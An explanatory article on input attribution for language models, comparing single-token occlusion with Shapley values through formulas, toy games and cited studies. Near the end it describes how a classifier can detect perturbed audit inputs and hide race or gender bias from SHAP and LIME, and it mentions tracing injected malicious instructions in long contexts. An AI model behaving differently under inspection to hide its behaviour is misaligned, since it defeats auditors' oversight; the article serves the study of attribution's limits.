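# Can single-token masking artifacts be ruled out when attributing language model outputs to input tokens?

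## What masking a token measures, and what can go wrong

Input attribution divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. For a language model, the parts are pieces of the prompt, and the simplest way to learn what one piece contributes is to hide it and run the model again. The 2026 revision of *Wait, It's All Token Noise?* (Mohammadi, 2024) did this with Meta's Muse Glimmer and a question about two flights. Flight A cost 200 dollars and took 5 hours, Flight B cost 350 dollars and took 2 hours, and the model had to answer with one letter. It gave "A" a probability of 0.438. Replacing the 200-dollar price with an underscore, and changing nothing else, lowered the log-odds of "A" by 1.88, which brings the probability down to roughly 0.11.

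Masking the price removes it from the prompt, but also puts an underscore in the middle of a sentence about money. The 1.88 reflects both changes, so it doesn't establish that the low price was a strong reason for choosing Flight A. It also comes from a single setting, with the other price, both travel times and all the surrounding words still present. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many partly masked prompts, have a reputation for handling such problems.

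### Terms and formulas

A *token* is the unit of text a language model reads, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post, uses the example question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens. Four of them ("Kr", "usty", "Kr", "ab") make up the restaurant's name.

The *score* is the number to be explained. Mohammadi uses the log-odds of one answer over the other, log[p(A)/p(B)], which is positive when "A" is the more likely reply. Contributions add on that scale, whereas a probability close to zero or one barely changes even when the log-odds change a lot. The blog post uses the log probability of a single next token, "No", which is about −1.02 for the Krusty Krab question, or a probability of 36%. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares whole answers, using the similarity between the reply to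 a partial prompt and the reply to the full one.

*Masking* part of the input means deleting it or replacing it with something else. The *replacement* is whatever takes its place, which can be nothing, an underscore, a mask token, a random token or a plausible word.

A *player* is a piece of the input that receives one credit. It can be a token, a word, a phrase or an edit. Mohammadi's flight prompt has 49 players, most of them words. A *coalition* is a set of players that are present while all the others are masked, and 49 players form 2⁴⁹ coalitions, more than 500 trillion. The empty coalition is the *reference*, the input with every player masked, and all credit is relative to it. Mohammadi's reference is a prompt of underscores. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) use an empty string in *llmSHAP*. They point out that a language model still responds to an empty string, so its score need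 not be zero.

Write N for the set of all n players and f(S) for the score of the prompt in which exactly the players of coalition S are present. The value of a coalition is its score measured from the reference:

v(S) = f(S) − f(∅)

*Single-token occlusion*, also called leave-one-out, masks one token of the complete prompt. It measures the *left-out effect* of player i:

v(N) − v(N∖{i})

The opposite experiment starts from the reference and restores one player. It gives the *alone effect*:

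v({i})

The *Shapley value* covers these two situations and every one in between. Start from the reference, add the players one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes when player i joins. The average of that change over all n! orders is the Shapley value, φᵢ. Grouping the orders by the set S of players that came before i gives the usual formula, in which s is the number of players in S and the sum runs over every coalition that does not contain i:

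φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which the players in S, and no others, come before i. It equals 1/n when S is empty or contains every player except i. The alone effect and the left-out effect therefore each have a weight of 1/n in the average, about 2% in a prompt of 49 players, and the intermediate coalitions have the remaining weight.

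The three numbers would be equal if players did not interact, but for the price of Flight A, Mohammadi reports a left-out effect of 1.88, an alone effect of 0.25 and a Shapley value of 0.19.

The case for the Shapley value over other averages rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N), the full difference between the complete prompt and the reference.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
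- Null player: a player that never changes the score receives zero.
- Additivity: when two games are added together, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all of these axioms. Some texts count three axioms, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, where the efficiency axiom also covers the null player. The theorem is about a rule for dividing up games in general, while an attribution concerns the single game defined by a particular prompt and model. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) largely closes this gap by showing that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when applied only to games built from a given game and its subgames.

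Left-out effects satisfy symmetry and the null player axiom but not efficiency. Naudot and colleagues give a two-player example in which the score is 1 if both players are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either player lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two left-out effects sum to 2, whereas efficiency requires them to sum to 1. The Shapley value of each player is one half.

### Where the two methods came from

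Occlusion began in computer vision, where Zeiler and Fergus (2014) covered patches of a picture and recorded how a classifier's output changed. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the idea to words. They erased a word from a film-review sentence and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the classifier did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a sentence that called a film flat but praised an actress. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose joint removal reversed the classifier's decision, so erasing several words at once is about as old in this field as erasing one.

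Shapley devised his formula to divide a joint payoff among the people who produced it. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, trace its use for scoring a model's input features to Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001). The general-purpose methods for explaining single predictions that appeared in 2008 still varied one feature at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, instead varied groups of features, called coalitions, and sampled them to keep the computation manageable. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP framework (2017) made the approach a standard tool, and Mohammadi (2024) and Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) applied it to the prompts of large language models.

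*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places 26 attribution methods in one family and sorts them by three choices: how a method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. If an analyst runs occlusion and Shapley attribution with the same underscore in place of removed tokens and the same log-odds, the two methods differ only in the summary.

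### Four sources of error

Occlusion measures a word's effect in only one context, the complete prompt. The measurement is correct for that context, since Muse Glimmer's score does drop by 1.88 when an underscore replaces the price. But it is a mistake to report that number as the word's contribution in general, because the effect can be very different in other contexts when words repeat one another or mean something only together. Naudot and colleagues call this leave-one-out method "limited in scope" for this reason and offer the Shapley value as the more principled extension.

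The model may also respond to the replacement, or to the broken text around it, and not only to the loss of information. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. This training doesn't teach them what a missing token looks like. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contrasts these with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked positions anywhere in a text and so learn that the mask token means "no information at this position". Autoregressive models have no learned equivalent, so padding tokens and zeroed-out embeddings are unfamiliar input to them. Mohammadi accepts the same point about underscores, describing the response to a heavily masked prompt as an extrapolation and the reference as "a defined baseline, not a neutral respondent".

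When the response to masking leans consistently in one direction, it has a name. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe missingness bias as a systematic distortion of predictions on masked inputs. Their illustration is a classifier of brain scans that correctly reports a tumour and then switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant regions, although the tumour is still in view. To measure the bias, one masks each feature at random with a fixed probability, counts how often the model predicts each class, and compares those frequencies with the frequencies on intact inputs:

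bias = KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on intact inputs)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and grows the more they differ. Sridhar and colleagues tested text as well as images. For text, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, with up to 90% of the words replaced by a placeholder string. They report that how severe the bias is depends strongly on the fraction of the input masked.

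Such a lean can give words false credit. Suppose that an underscore lowers the log-odds of "A" by half a point wherever it stands. The left-out effect of every word in the flight prompt then includes half a point in favour of "A", even for words that have no bearing on the choice. An analyst who looked at one word at a time could not tell this from real influence.

The choice of which unit to mask can also cause problems. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, study models that read table rows written out as text, and they warn against masking the "5" in "Age: 50". This may leave "Age: 0", an invalid value that can cause errors unrelated to how much age matters. Deleting the other digit is arguably worse, because "Age: 5" is ordinary text and contains no sign that a digit is missing. The change in score then reflects the difference between a fifty-year-old and a child, not the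 effect of removing the age. Chaudhary and colleagues instead mask the whole field, name and value together. Mohammadi likewise treats a number and its unit as one player, and notes that some tokenizers split "flights" into "fl" and "ights", neither of which would help even a human reader choose. Deleting only "usty" from the question about the restaurant leaves "Is this the Kr Krab?", and it is hard to say what the resulting number would measure. For running text, Mosca and colleagues consider even single words too restrictive a unit, because a word's contribution depends so heavily on its neighbours.

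Finally, the estimate may be noisy. A model that samples its replies can give different answers to the same masked prompt, and Naudot and colleagues show that this can break efficiency. Efficiency holds because, when all the players' values are added up, the score of every intermediate coalition appears with both a plus and a minus sign and cancels out. If each appearance triggers a fresh call to the model, the scores differ and leave a remainder. Storing one result per coalition and reusing it restores the sum, although the stored result is still a random draw. Noise can also come from the choice of coalitions, since scoring all 500 trillion prompts is infeasible. Mohammadi sampled 1,000 orders, which gives the price's Shapley value of 0.19 a standard error of 0.02. The left-out effect of 1.88 has neither kind of noise, because it needs only two prompts and Mohammadi read the probabilities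 directly from the model.

In the strict sense, a *masking artifact* is a change in score caused by the way a token is masked. Of these problems, only the response to the replacement and the response to broken text qualify. Both would disappear if we had a perfect eraser that removed what a piece of text says and disturbed nothing else. Even with that eraser, occlusion would still measure each word's effect only in the complete prompt, credit could still be assigned to half a number, and sampled replies would still vary. People often use the phrase for the dependence on a single context too, which makes it easy to claim more for Shapley values than the argument behind them supports.

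### The claim in two forms

The weak form of the claim is that averaging over coalitions removes the dependence on a single context. Horovicz and Goldshmidt reason along these lines when they credit their method with capturing "nuanced interactions between tokens". The strong form is that averaging removes masking artifacts altogether, so that a token's Shapley value reflects only the token's content.

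Mohammadi gives the price of Flight A an attribution score of 1.88 by occlusion but 0.19 by Shapley value. The scores may differ because the price matters much less in prompts where most of the other words are missing, or because Shapley averaging removed a response to the underscore.

Some algebra keeps the possibilities apart. Split the score of every coalition into two parts, f(S) = g(S) + b(S), where g(S) is the score the model would give if the masked pieces were merely unknown and b(S) is whatever the masking itself adds. Nobody can read off g and b separately, because any real prompt has to put something, or nothing, in the gap. By additivity, though, a player's Shapley value splits the same way:

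φᵢ(f) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(b)

The weak form concerns how the average is taken, and it would be useful even with a perfect eraser, for which b is zero everywhere. The strong form holds with a real replacement only if φᵢ(b) is zero for every player.

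## What averaging over coalitions corrects

The weak form of the claim is easiest to judge in small games, because the analyst sets the score of every coalition. No replacement token can distort those scores, so any difference between two attributions comes from how they summarize the scores. The table shows four such games. For the two-token games, it lists the scores with neither token present, only the first, only the second, and both. Within each game, all tokens have the same effects and the same Shapley value.

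| Game | Coalition scores | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Shapley value | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Complementary | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two of three | 1 with two or three tokens, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Cancelling | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

### Redundant and complementary tokens

The redundant game describes a prompt that states one fact twice. Either statement raises the score from 0 to 2, and the other adds nothing. Token A has an alone effect of 2 − 0 = 2 and a left-out effect of 2 − 2 = 0, because token B still supplies the fact when A is removed. A adds 2 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 1. B's value is also 1, and the two sum to 2, the full difference between the complete prompt and the reference. The left-out effects sum to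 0 and the alone effects to 4.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this pattern in 2010 to argue against methods that vary one feature at a time. Someone who knows Boolean logic can tell that (1 OR 1) is 1 even when the first value is hidden, so the first value seems irrelevant, and by the same reasoning so does the second. Their Shapley calculation for this example treats a hidden value as equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both values hidden, the result is 1 with probability 3/4. Revealing either value raises that probability to 1, a gain of 1/4, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each value 1/8.

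The complementary game is the two-player example from Naudot and colleagues with the score doubled. A's alone effect is 0 and its left-out effect is 2, the full score, so the left-out effects again add up to twice the total. A's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 2, or 1, as in the redundant game.

Each token's Shapley value must be 1 in both games, because the shares must add up to the total and interchangeable tokens must receive equal shares. An analyst who reports only Shapley values therefore discards the information needed to distinguish these two opposite games, which the alone and left-out effects provide. The value of 1 also doesn't predict the result of any single experiment, since adding a token changes the score by either 0 or 2 in both games.

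Each simple test catches effects that the other misses, but some effects escape both. In the two-of-three game, three tokens are present, and any two of them suffice for a score of 1. Adding one token to the reference leaves the score at 0, and removing one from the complete prompt leaves it at 1, so every alone effect and every left-out effect is zero. But when the tokens are added to the reference one at a time, the score always rises when the second token joins. Each token is second in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6 = 1/3.

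The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If any k of n tokens suffice, the score jumps when the k-th token joins, and each token has a Shapley value of 1/n. Both simple tests give every token zero when 1 < k < n.

### Votes in a chain of thought

Leo Gao gave up single-token tests in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (2023) because of a problem like the one in the two-of-three game. A chain of thought is the text a language model writes to work through a problem before answering, and Gao wanted to know whether the answers depended on the written steps. He had GPT-4 solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and kept the chains that ended in a correct answer. He then replaced a randomly chosen number in each chain with another within three of it, deleted everything after that number and let the model continue.

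A model that strictly followed its own written steps would carry the error through to a wrong answer almost every time. GPT-4 recovered the right answer in 68% of cases and the older GPT-3.5 in 33%, with 100 problems per setting. GPT-4 also recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on problems it had failed to solve without a chain of thought.

Gao pointed out that we would expect these results if the written numbers hardly matter, but also if the model reads a value from several places in its context and uses the most common one. In the second case, changing one place barely moves the output, even though a lot of information flows from all of them. With three such places, each would receive a Shapley value of one third.

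Gao therefore estimated Shapley values for the numbers in an example chain, hiding them with underscores and recording the log probability of each later number. The credit was more spread out in more capable models. Its entropy, which is higher when the credit is more even, was 0.80 for text-davinci-001 and 1.13 for GPT-4. This comparison covers a single example, and he had set negative Shapley values to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one.

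The vote is a possible explanation that Gao did not observe directly. He wrote that the mechanism was still unknown and listed typo correction as another candidate, in which the model may notice a wrong number and carry on with the one it expected. If the model instead recalculates the missing number from the original question, and the analyst masks only numbers in the chain, leaving the question in place, then restoring the number changes nothing in any coalition and its Shapley value is zero. Averaging over coalitions can reveal redundancy between pieces of text that the analyst masks, but not redundancy with text that stays in every prompt or with facts the model learned in training.

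Researchers have since looked for ways to trace dependence between steps with less computation. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues fit a causal model to the steps, using a number of model runs that grows only linearly with the number of steps.

### Why a needed passage gets credit

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) prove the argument from redundancy and complementarity. They look for the passages in a long context that caused a particular output, for example after an attacker has hidden a malicious instruction in a document, so the players are passages rather than tokens.

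In one of their examples, two texts are complementary. The question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. According to one text, Alice is taller than Bob, and according to the other, Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither supports the answer by itself, so testing each text alone misses both. In another example, two parts of the context are redundant. The question is when the second season of *Andor* was released, and the context contains a true sentence with the date and an injected instruction to output the same date. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so leave-one-out misses both.

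Wang and colleagues define an idealized game for each pattern. T is the set of passages responsible for an output, and the score is 1 if the model produces that output and 0 otherwise. In a unanimity game, the model produces the output exactly when every passage in T is present. In an existence game, it produces the output exactly when at least one passage in T is present.

A passage from T raises the score from 0 to 1 when it joins first in an existence game or last in a unanimity game. In either game, these orders make up 1/n of all orders, and the passage never lowers the score in the rest, so its Shapley value is positive. A passage outside T never changes the score, so its value is zero. By symmetry and efficiency, if T contains m passages, each receives 1/m.

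Wang and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by inserting a malicious instruction five times, at random places, into each of 100 documents from the MuSiQue dataset. The documents averaged about 11,000 words, and they cut them into passages of 100 words. They measured precision, the share of the passages selected by a method that contained part of the instruction. Precision was 0.17 for leave-one-out, 0.68 for Shapley values and 0.94 for alone effects.

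The low figure for leave-one-out is expected in the redundant game, because removing any one copy of the instruction leaves four others. But the simplest test, which measures alone effects, did better than Shapley values here. It is ideal for this case because each copy of the instruction can produce the output by itself.

The Shapley estimates also came from only five random orders, which Wang and colleagues chose to keep compute similar across methods. In a perfect existence game with five copies, the copy that joins first in each order gets all the credit, so with five orders only about 67% of the copies would get any credit on average. Much of the shortfall may therefore be sampling error. The experiment is good evidence against leave-one-out for repeated text, but it cannot show how well exact Shapley values would have done.

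Alone effects would fail on the question about Alice and Charlie, and an analyst rarely knows beforehand which pattern a context contains. Often it contains both. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind a generated search answer, starts from the observation that the information in retrieved sources is partly overlapping and partly complementary. The Shapley value gives a positive result for either pattern, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a different test for each.

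In their system, Wang and colleagues average only the largest changes, for example the top 20%. They argue that a plain average dilutes the signal, because the text about Bob and Charlie adds a lot when the text about Alice and Bob is present and little when it is absent. The resulting scores are no longer Shapley values and no longer add up to the total. This is fine for finding passages that matter in some coalition, but not for dividing credit among them.

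### Duplicated agents

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the most extreme example of redundancy. Its players are language model agents, each with its own role, rather than tokens. In the worked example, three agents give the same perfect answer, and any non-empty group of them scores 14 points. Leave-one-out assigns each agent 0, whereas the Shapley value assigns each 14/3.

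They also ran a three-agent workflow on 50 medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark and compared leave-one-out with exact Shapley values. The rank correlation between the two was 0.575, and it fell to 0.000 when they gave every agent an identical clone.

That collapse follows from the design. Because each agent always has a perfect clone, removing one agent changes nothing, so every leave-one-out effect is zero and there is no ranking to compare. Leave-one-out was compared against Shapley values, so the correlation measures how far it departs from them rather than from an independent truth. Repetition in a prompt is also seldom as exact as a clone.

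One of their ordinary cases, without clones, is closer to real text. The Shapley values of agents A, B and C were 3, 11 and 0, and the leave-one-out effects were 0, 8 and 0. These numbers fit a partial overlap, although Jiang and colleagues present the case as one where leave-one-out fails without redundancy. Suppose that C is irrelevant, that A's answer earns 6 points by itself, that B's earns 14, and that B's answer already covers everything in A's. A then contributes 6 if it joins before B and 0 if it joins after, an average of 3. B contributes 14 if it joins before A and 8 if it joins after, an average of 11. Leave-one-out measures only what each agent adds after the others have joined, so it gives A a score of 0.

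### When the average is zero

The proof for needed passages relies on the fact that adding text never lowers the score in unanimity and existence games. Ordinary language often lacks this property. In the sentence "It is not unlikely", for example, the players could be "not" and "un", masked by deletion, and the score could measure how strongly a model's output indicates that the event is improbable. The idealized coalition scores are then 0 for "It is likely", 1 for both "It is not likely" and "It is unlikely", and 0 for the full sentence, because the two negations cancel.

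Each token raises the score by 1 if it joins first and lowers it by 1 if it joins second, so both Shapley values are zero. Yet adding or removing either token always changes the score. Occlusion detects this influence because removing either token from the complete prompt raises the score by 1, giving each a left-out effect of −1.

More samples would not help, because the zeros follow exactly from the axioms. The complete prompt and the reference have the same score, so efficiency requires the two values to add up to zero. Symmetry requires them to be equal, so both are zero. The converse of the null player axiom is false, so a token with a value of zero may still change the score every time it is added.

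The same thing can happen when the total is large, without the warning that a total of zero might give. If we add a third token that contributes 5 in every context, the total becomes 5, and by additivity the three Shapley values are 5, 0 and 0. These look like the values of one important token and two with no effect, but the left-out effects are 5, −1 and −1.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) take this objection further. They define a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that is enough to fix the prediction. The second paper outlines how to construct Boolean functions, with any number of variables from three up, in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of exactly zero. With four or more variables, an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero value in the same example.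 The first paper concludes that Shapley values need not correlate with relevance at all.

Constructions like these prove that the problem can occur, but not how often. Exact cancellation is probably rare in the log-odds of a real language model. Partial cancellation doesn't require opposing effects to be exactly equal, and it shrinks a token's value without making it zero.

An analyst who samples orders can check for this without running the model again, because the sampling already records the individual changes. For the price of Flight A, Mohammadi's standard error of 0.02 over 1,000 orders implies that single changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 if the orders were independent, about three times the Shapley value of 0.19. The price must have changed the output by far more than 0.19 in some contexts, and it may have had the opposite effect in others.

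### Necessity in the prompt as written

The left-out effect also measures how far the complete prompt depends on this token, which is what someone needs to know to shorten a prompt without changing its answer. Deleting one token changes nothing in the redundant game but lowers the value by 2 in the complementary game. The Shapley value is 1 in both games, so an editor who relied on it would misjudge the effect of the deletion each time.

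*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies long documents with charts and tables, in which the same fact tends to appear more than once. In one document, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Masking one region tests whether that region is necessary, while masking every place that states the fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test identifies which place the model took the fact from, and the paper separates that question from the other two, which people often confuse with it.

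The gap between the first two tests is large. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers for which a copy existed survived when the annotated region was masked but failed when every known copy was masked too. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 30 of 32 correct answers under the first test and 17 under the second. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model. Despite the gap, Yuan and colleagues treat the verdict "unnecessary" as correct for the region, but it is an error to conclude from it that the answer doesn't depend on the document.

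If the analyst knows where the copies are, masking them together is also a remedy, and it takes only one additional prompt. The Shapley value needs many prompts but no list of copies. It does not show which copy the model used. If a model always used the first copy and turned to the second only when the first was missing, the coalition scores would still be 0, 2, 2, 2, and both copies would receive 1.

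The distinction between necessity and a share of the total explains much of the puzzle about the price in the flight prompt. The left-out effect of 1.88 measures how much the complete prompt depends on the price, and the Shapley value of 0.19 measures the price's share of the difference between the complete prompt and a prompt of underscores. The Shapley value is smaller even than the alone effect of 0.25, which is possible because the left-out and alone effects together carry only 2/49 of the weight. The mean change across the 47 intermediate positions is about 0.15, so the complete prompt is a very unusual context for this token. An analyst who took 1.88 as typical would overestimate the price's effect by a factor of about twelve, and averaging over coalitions corrects that mistake.

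The games cannot show that averaging over coalitions corrects anything else, because they contain no response to masking that it could remove. It is still unknown how much of the 0.19 comes from Muse Glimmer's response to the underscores.

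## What averaging over coalitions leaves in place

*Shapley in Context* (2026), a paper about financial text, comes close to claiming that averaging removes masking artifacts altogether. It uses baseline Shapley values, which replace every removed token with a fixed substitute, and concludes from the axioms they satisfy that they are "a reliable tool" for interpreting language models. But the axioms only govern how to divide up a given set of coalition scores. They apply equally whether those scores reflect the content of the prompt or the model's reaction to a row of underscores.

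The efficiency axiom even gives the total error. With b(S) again standing for what the masking itself adds to a coalition's score, b(N) = 0, because the complete prompt contains no masks. Applying efficiency to b gives

φ₁(b) + φ₂(b) + … + φₙ(b) = b(N) − b(∅) = −b(∅)

The errors in the Shapley values therefore add up to −b(∅), the gap between the score the model would give with no information about the tokens and the score it actually gives the reference. The strong form requires every error to be zero, so it can hold only if this gap is zero. A zero gap doesn't guarantee that it holds, because positive and negative errors can cancel in the sum. Sampling more orders doesn't remove the errors, because the equation describes exact Shapley values.

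### How the average changes an artifact

The simplest artifact depends only on the number of masks. Suppose that masking k of the n tokens lowers the score by d(k), regardless of the tokens' content, with d(0) = 0. Occlusion compares the complete prompt with a prompt that has one mask, so it adds d(1) to every token's credit.

The Shapley value adds d(n)/n. The reference has a cost of d(n), so by efficiency the errors add up to d(n), and by symmetry all n tokens have the same error. Adding the tokens one at a time leads to the same result. Restoring a token when k are masked recovers d(k) − d(k − 1), and each token is equally likely to be the one restored at each step, so its average gain is

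(1/n) × [(d(1) − d(0)) + (d(2) − d(1)) + … + (d(n) − d(n − 1))] = d(n)/n

The table gives the error in each token's credit for a prompt of ten tokens.

| Cost of masking | Error from occlusion | Error from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for any number of masks from one to ten | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0 for one mask, 5 for all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for each mask | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the first mask causes the whole artifact, averaging reduces it to a tenth of its size. This might happen if a model reacts to any sign of a corrupted prompt and further corruption makes no difference. In the second row, a single gap causes no artifact, but a prompt of nothing but underscores pushes the model towards one answer. Occlusion then has no error, but averaging adds an artifact to every token's score. When every mask adds the same artifact, as in the earlier example of an underscore that always lowers the log-odds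 by half a point, the two methods have the same error.

With distortion of this kind, Shapley values have the smaller error whenever the average mask adds less distortion than the first one. Whether real models behave this way has to be tested. Sridhar and colleagues report a link between missingness bias and the fraction masked, which is evidence against distortion that stays flat after the first mask, though their measure doesn't show the shape of d(k).

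An error that is the same for every token doesn't change how the tokens rank, but it can still mislead. In the second row of the table, an irrelevant token has a Shapley value of 0.5, and a token that really lowers the score by 0.5 has a value of zero. The errors also add up when an analyst sums the values of the tokens in a phrase, so a six-token phrase would receive 3 points of false credit.

Artifacts that belong to a particular token are worse, because they do change the order. Suppose that masking a closing quotation mark leads the model to treat the rest of the prompt as part of the quotation, and that this lowers the score by h in every context. The left-out effect of the quotation mark then includes the full h. So does its Shapley value, because restoring the mark raises the score by h whichever other tokens are present, and averaging over coalitions leaves that constant unchanged.

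These results limit how much the underscores could have contributed to the Shapley value of 0.19 for the price of Flight A. If the drop in log-odds from masking depended only on the number of masks, it would have to reach 49 × 0.19, or about 9.3, to account for the whole value. A drop that large would turn an even choice into odds of about 11,000 to 1 against "A", so this explanation is unlikely. But an artifact specific to masking the price would only have to lower the log-odds by 0.19 in each context, and averaging over more coalitions would never reveal it.

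### Most of the average comes from damaged prompts

The Shapley formula gives equal weight to every coalition size. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, make this explicit by first averaging a feature's effect over all coalitions of one size and then averaging over the sizes. If Δₛ(i) is the average change in score when player i joins a coalition of s players, then

φᵢ = (1/n) × [Δ₀(i) + Δ₁(i) + … + Δₙ₋₁(i)]

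The first term is the alone effect and the last is the left-out effect. In a prompt of 50 words, each term has a weight of 2%, so the prompt missing only the word in question has the same weight as all 63 trillion coalitions of 24 other words combined. About half the weight falls on prompts that lack more than half their words, and only 10% falls on comparisons that add the word to a prompt missing at most five words.

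This matters because masking can weaken the model's response to the remaining words as well as shift the score. Suppose that, with a perfect eraser, one word in a 50-word prompt would add 1 point in every context and the others would add nothing. The real model responds to that word only when at most four words are masked, and otherwise its score is 0. Occlusion correctly gives the word a credit of 1 and every other word 0. Averaging over coalitions introduces an error, because the word raises the score only if it is one of the last five to join, so its Shapley value is 5/50 = 0.1. The other 49 words share the remaining 0.9, because in every other joining order the score rises when one of them reduces the number of masked words to four.

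In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) observed a similar pattern in images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognize the digits, replaced hidden pixels with pixels from other images, and plotted each pixel's average contribution against the size of the coalition it joined. The contributions came mainly from very large coalitions, because the network's predictions were sensible only when few pixels came from other images. When the replacements fitted the visible pixels, the network needed far fewer original pixels to make sensible predictions.

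The same thing may have happened with the flight prompt, where the price has far less effect at intermediate coalition sizes than in the complete prompt. Muse Glimmer may respond strongly to the price in a readable prompt but only weakly when it is surrounded by dozens of underscores, in which case 0.19 understates its importance. Or the price may matter only in comparison with the other price and the travel times, as in the complementary game. The coalition scores fit both explanations, so they show that the left-out effect of 1.88 is unusual among the masked prompts Mohammadi tested, but they don't show that it is unusual among prompts a person might write.

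Kwon and Zou object to the equal weights for a different reason. They argue that efficiency requires these weights even when some coalition sizes are more informative than others. In one example, they use a linear model with two correlated features and call a feature more influential if knowing it alone brings the expected prediction closer to the actual one. For some inputs, the Shapley value ranked the less influential feature first, and the range of such inputs was larger when the correlation was 0.6 than when it was 0.2. They computed the scores from the known distribution of the features, so the failure came from the equal weights and not from masking artifacts. Their method gives up efficiency and learns the weights from data.

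Changing the weights can also remove an artifact, if the analyst knows where it arises. In the first row of the table, the entire artifact arises with the first mask, so giving the left-out effect zero weight removes the error. In the second row, removing the error requires putting all the weight on the left-out effect, which is occlusion. *FW-Shapley* (2025), which estimates such weighted values, warns against settings that skew the weights too heavily towards certain coalition sizes. The right choice depends on d(k), which an analyst can't observe separately from the loss of content.

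### Two models with the same behaviour

Two models can agree on all natural text and still have different Shapley values. This objection doesn't depend on any assumption about how masking affects the score. Suppose both models give the same score to every prompt a person would write, and no such prompt contains the underscores used for masking. A Shapley calculation on n tokens uses the scores of 2ⁿ prompts, and all but the complete prompt contain underscores, so the models have to agree on only one of those scores.

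The remaining freedom is enough to produce any attribution, whatever the model does on natural text. For any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the second model can score a masked prompt as the complete prompt's score minus cᵢ for every masked token i. Restoring token i then always adds cᵢ, so cᵢ is both its Shapley value and its left-out effect. Deletion leaves somewhat less freedom, because some shortened prompts are natural text, such as "It is likely" in the earlier example. But deleting half the words of a prompt at random seldom leaves a normal sentence.

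Frye and colleagues give a version of this argument for ordinary data tables. Features in real data are related, so one can sometimes work out a feature x₁ from the others through some function ψ. Take any model f and define a second one by

f̃(x₂, …, xₙ) = f(ψ(x₂, …, xₙ), x₂, …, xₙ)

The two models give the same output for all real data, but f̃ never reads x₁. If x₁ is a person's sex, for instance, f̃ can reconstruct it from columns such as marital role and treat men and women exactly as f does. The usual Shapley calculation replaces hidden features with values from randomly chosen rows, which breaks the relation between the columns. It gives sex a value of zero in f̃, although f̃ discriminates as much as f.

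Although ordinary language models aren't designed to behave strangely on masked prompts, training on natural text doesn't determine how they respond to a page of underscores, so models that users would find identical could respond differently. How serious this is depends on the purpose of the attribution. Someone who wants to know which inputs a network reads may regard zero as the right answer for f̃, but it would badly mislead someone checking whether the network's decisions vary with sex.

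### Demonstrations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this freedom in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* to hide discrimination from SHAP and from LIME, another method that explains predictions by altering the input. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier but must let regulators test it. The company builds a second classifier that detects whether a row of data is real or altered. If the row looks real, it makes the biased prediction. Otherwise, it makes a harmless prediction based on irrelevant features.

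Slack and colleagues tested this on three tabular datasets, covering criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS dataset), crime in US communities and German loan applicants. The biased classifiers relied entirely on race for the first two and on gender for the third. With one irrelevant feature as a decoy, the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in SHAP's ranking for 84% of the defendants, 100% of the communities and 85% of the loan applicants. With two decoys, which they tried only on the first two datasets, it succeeded for 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities. They attribute the drop to efficiency, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out.

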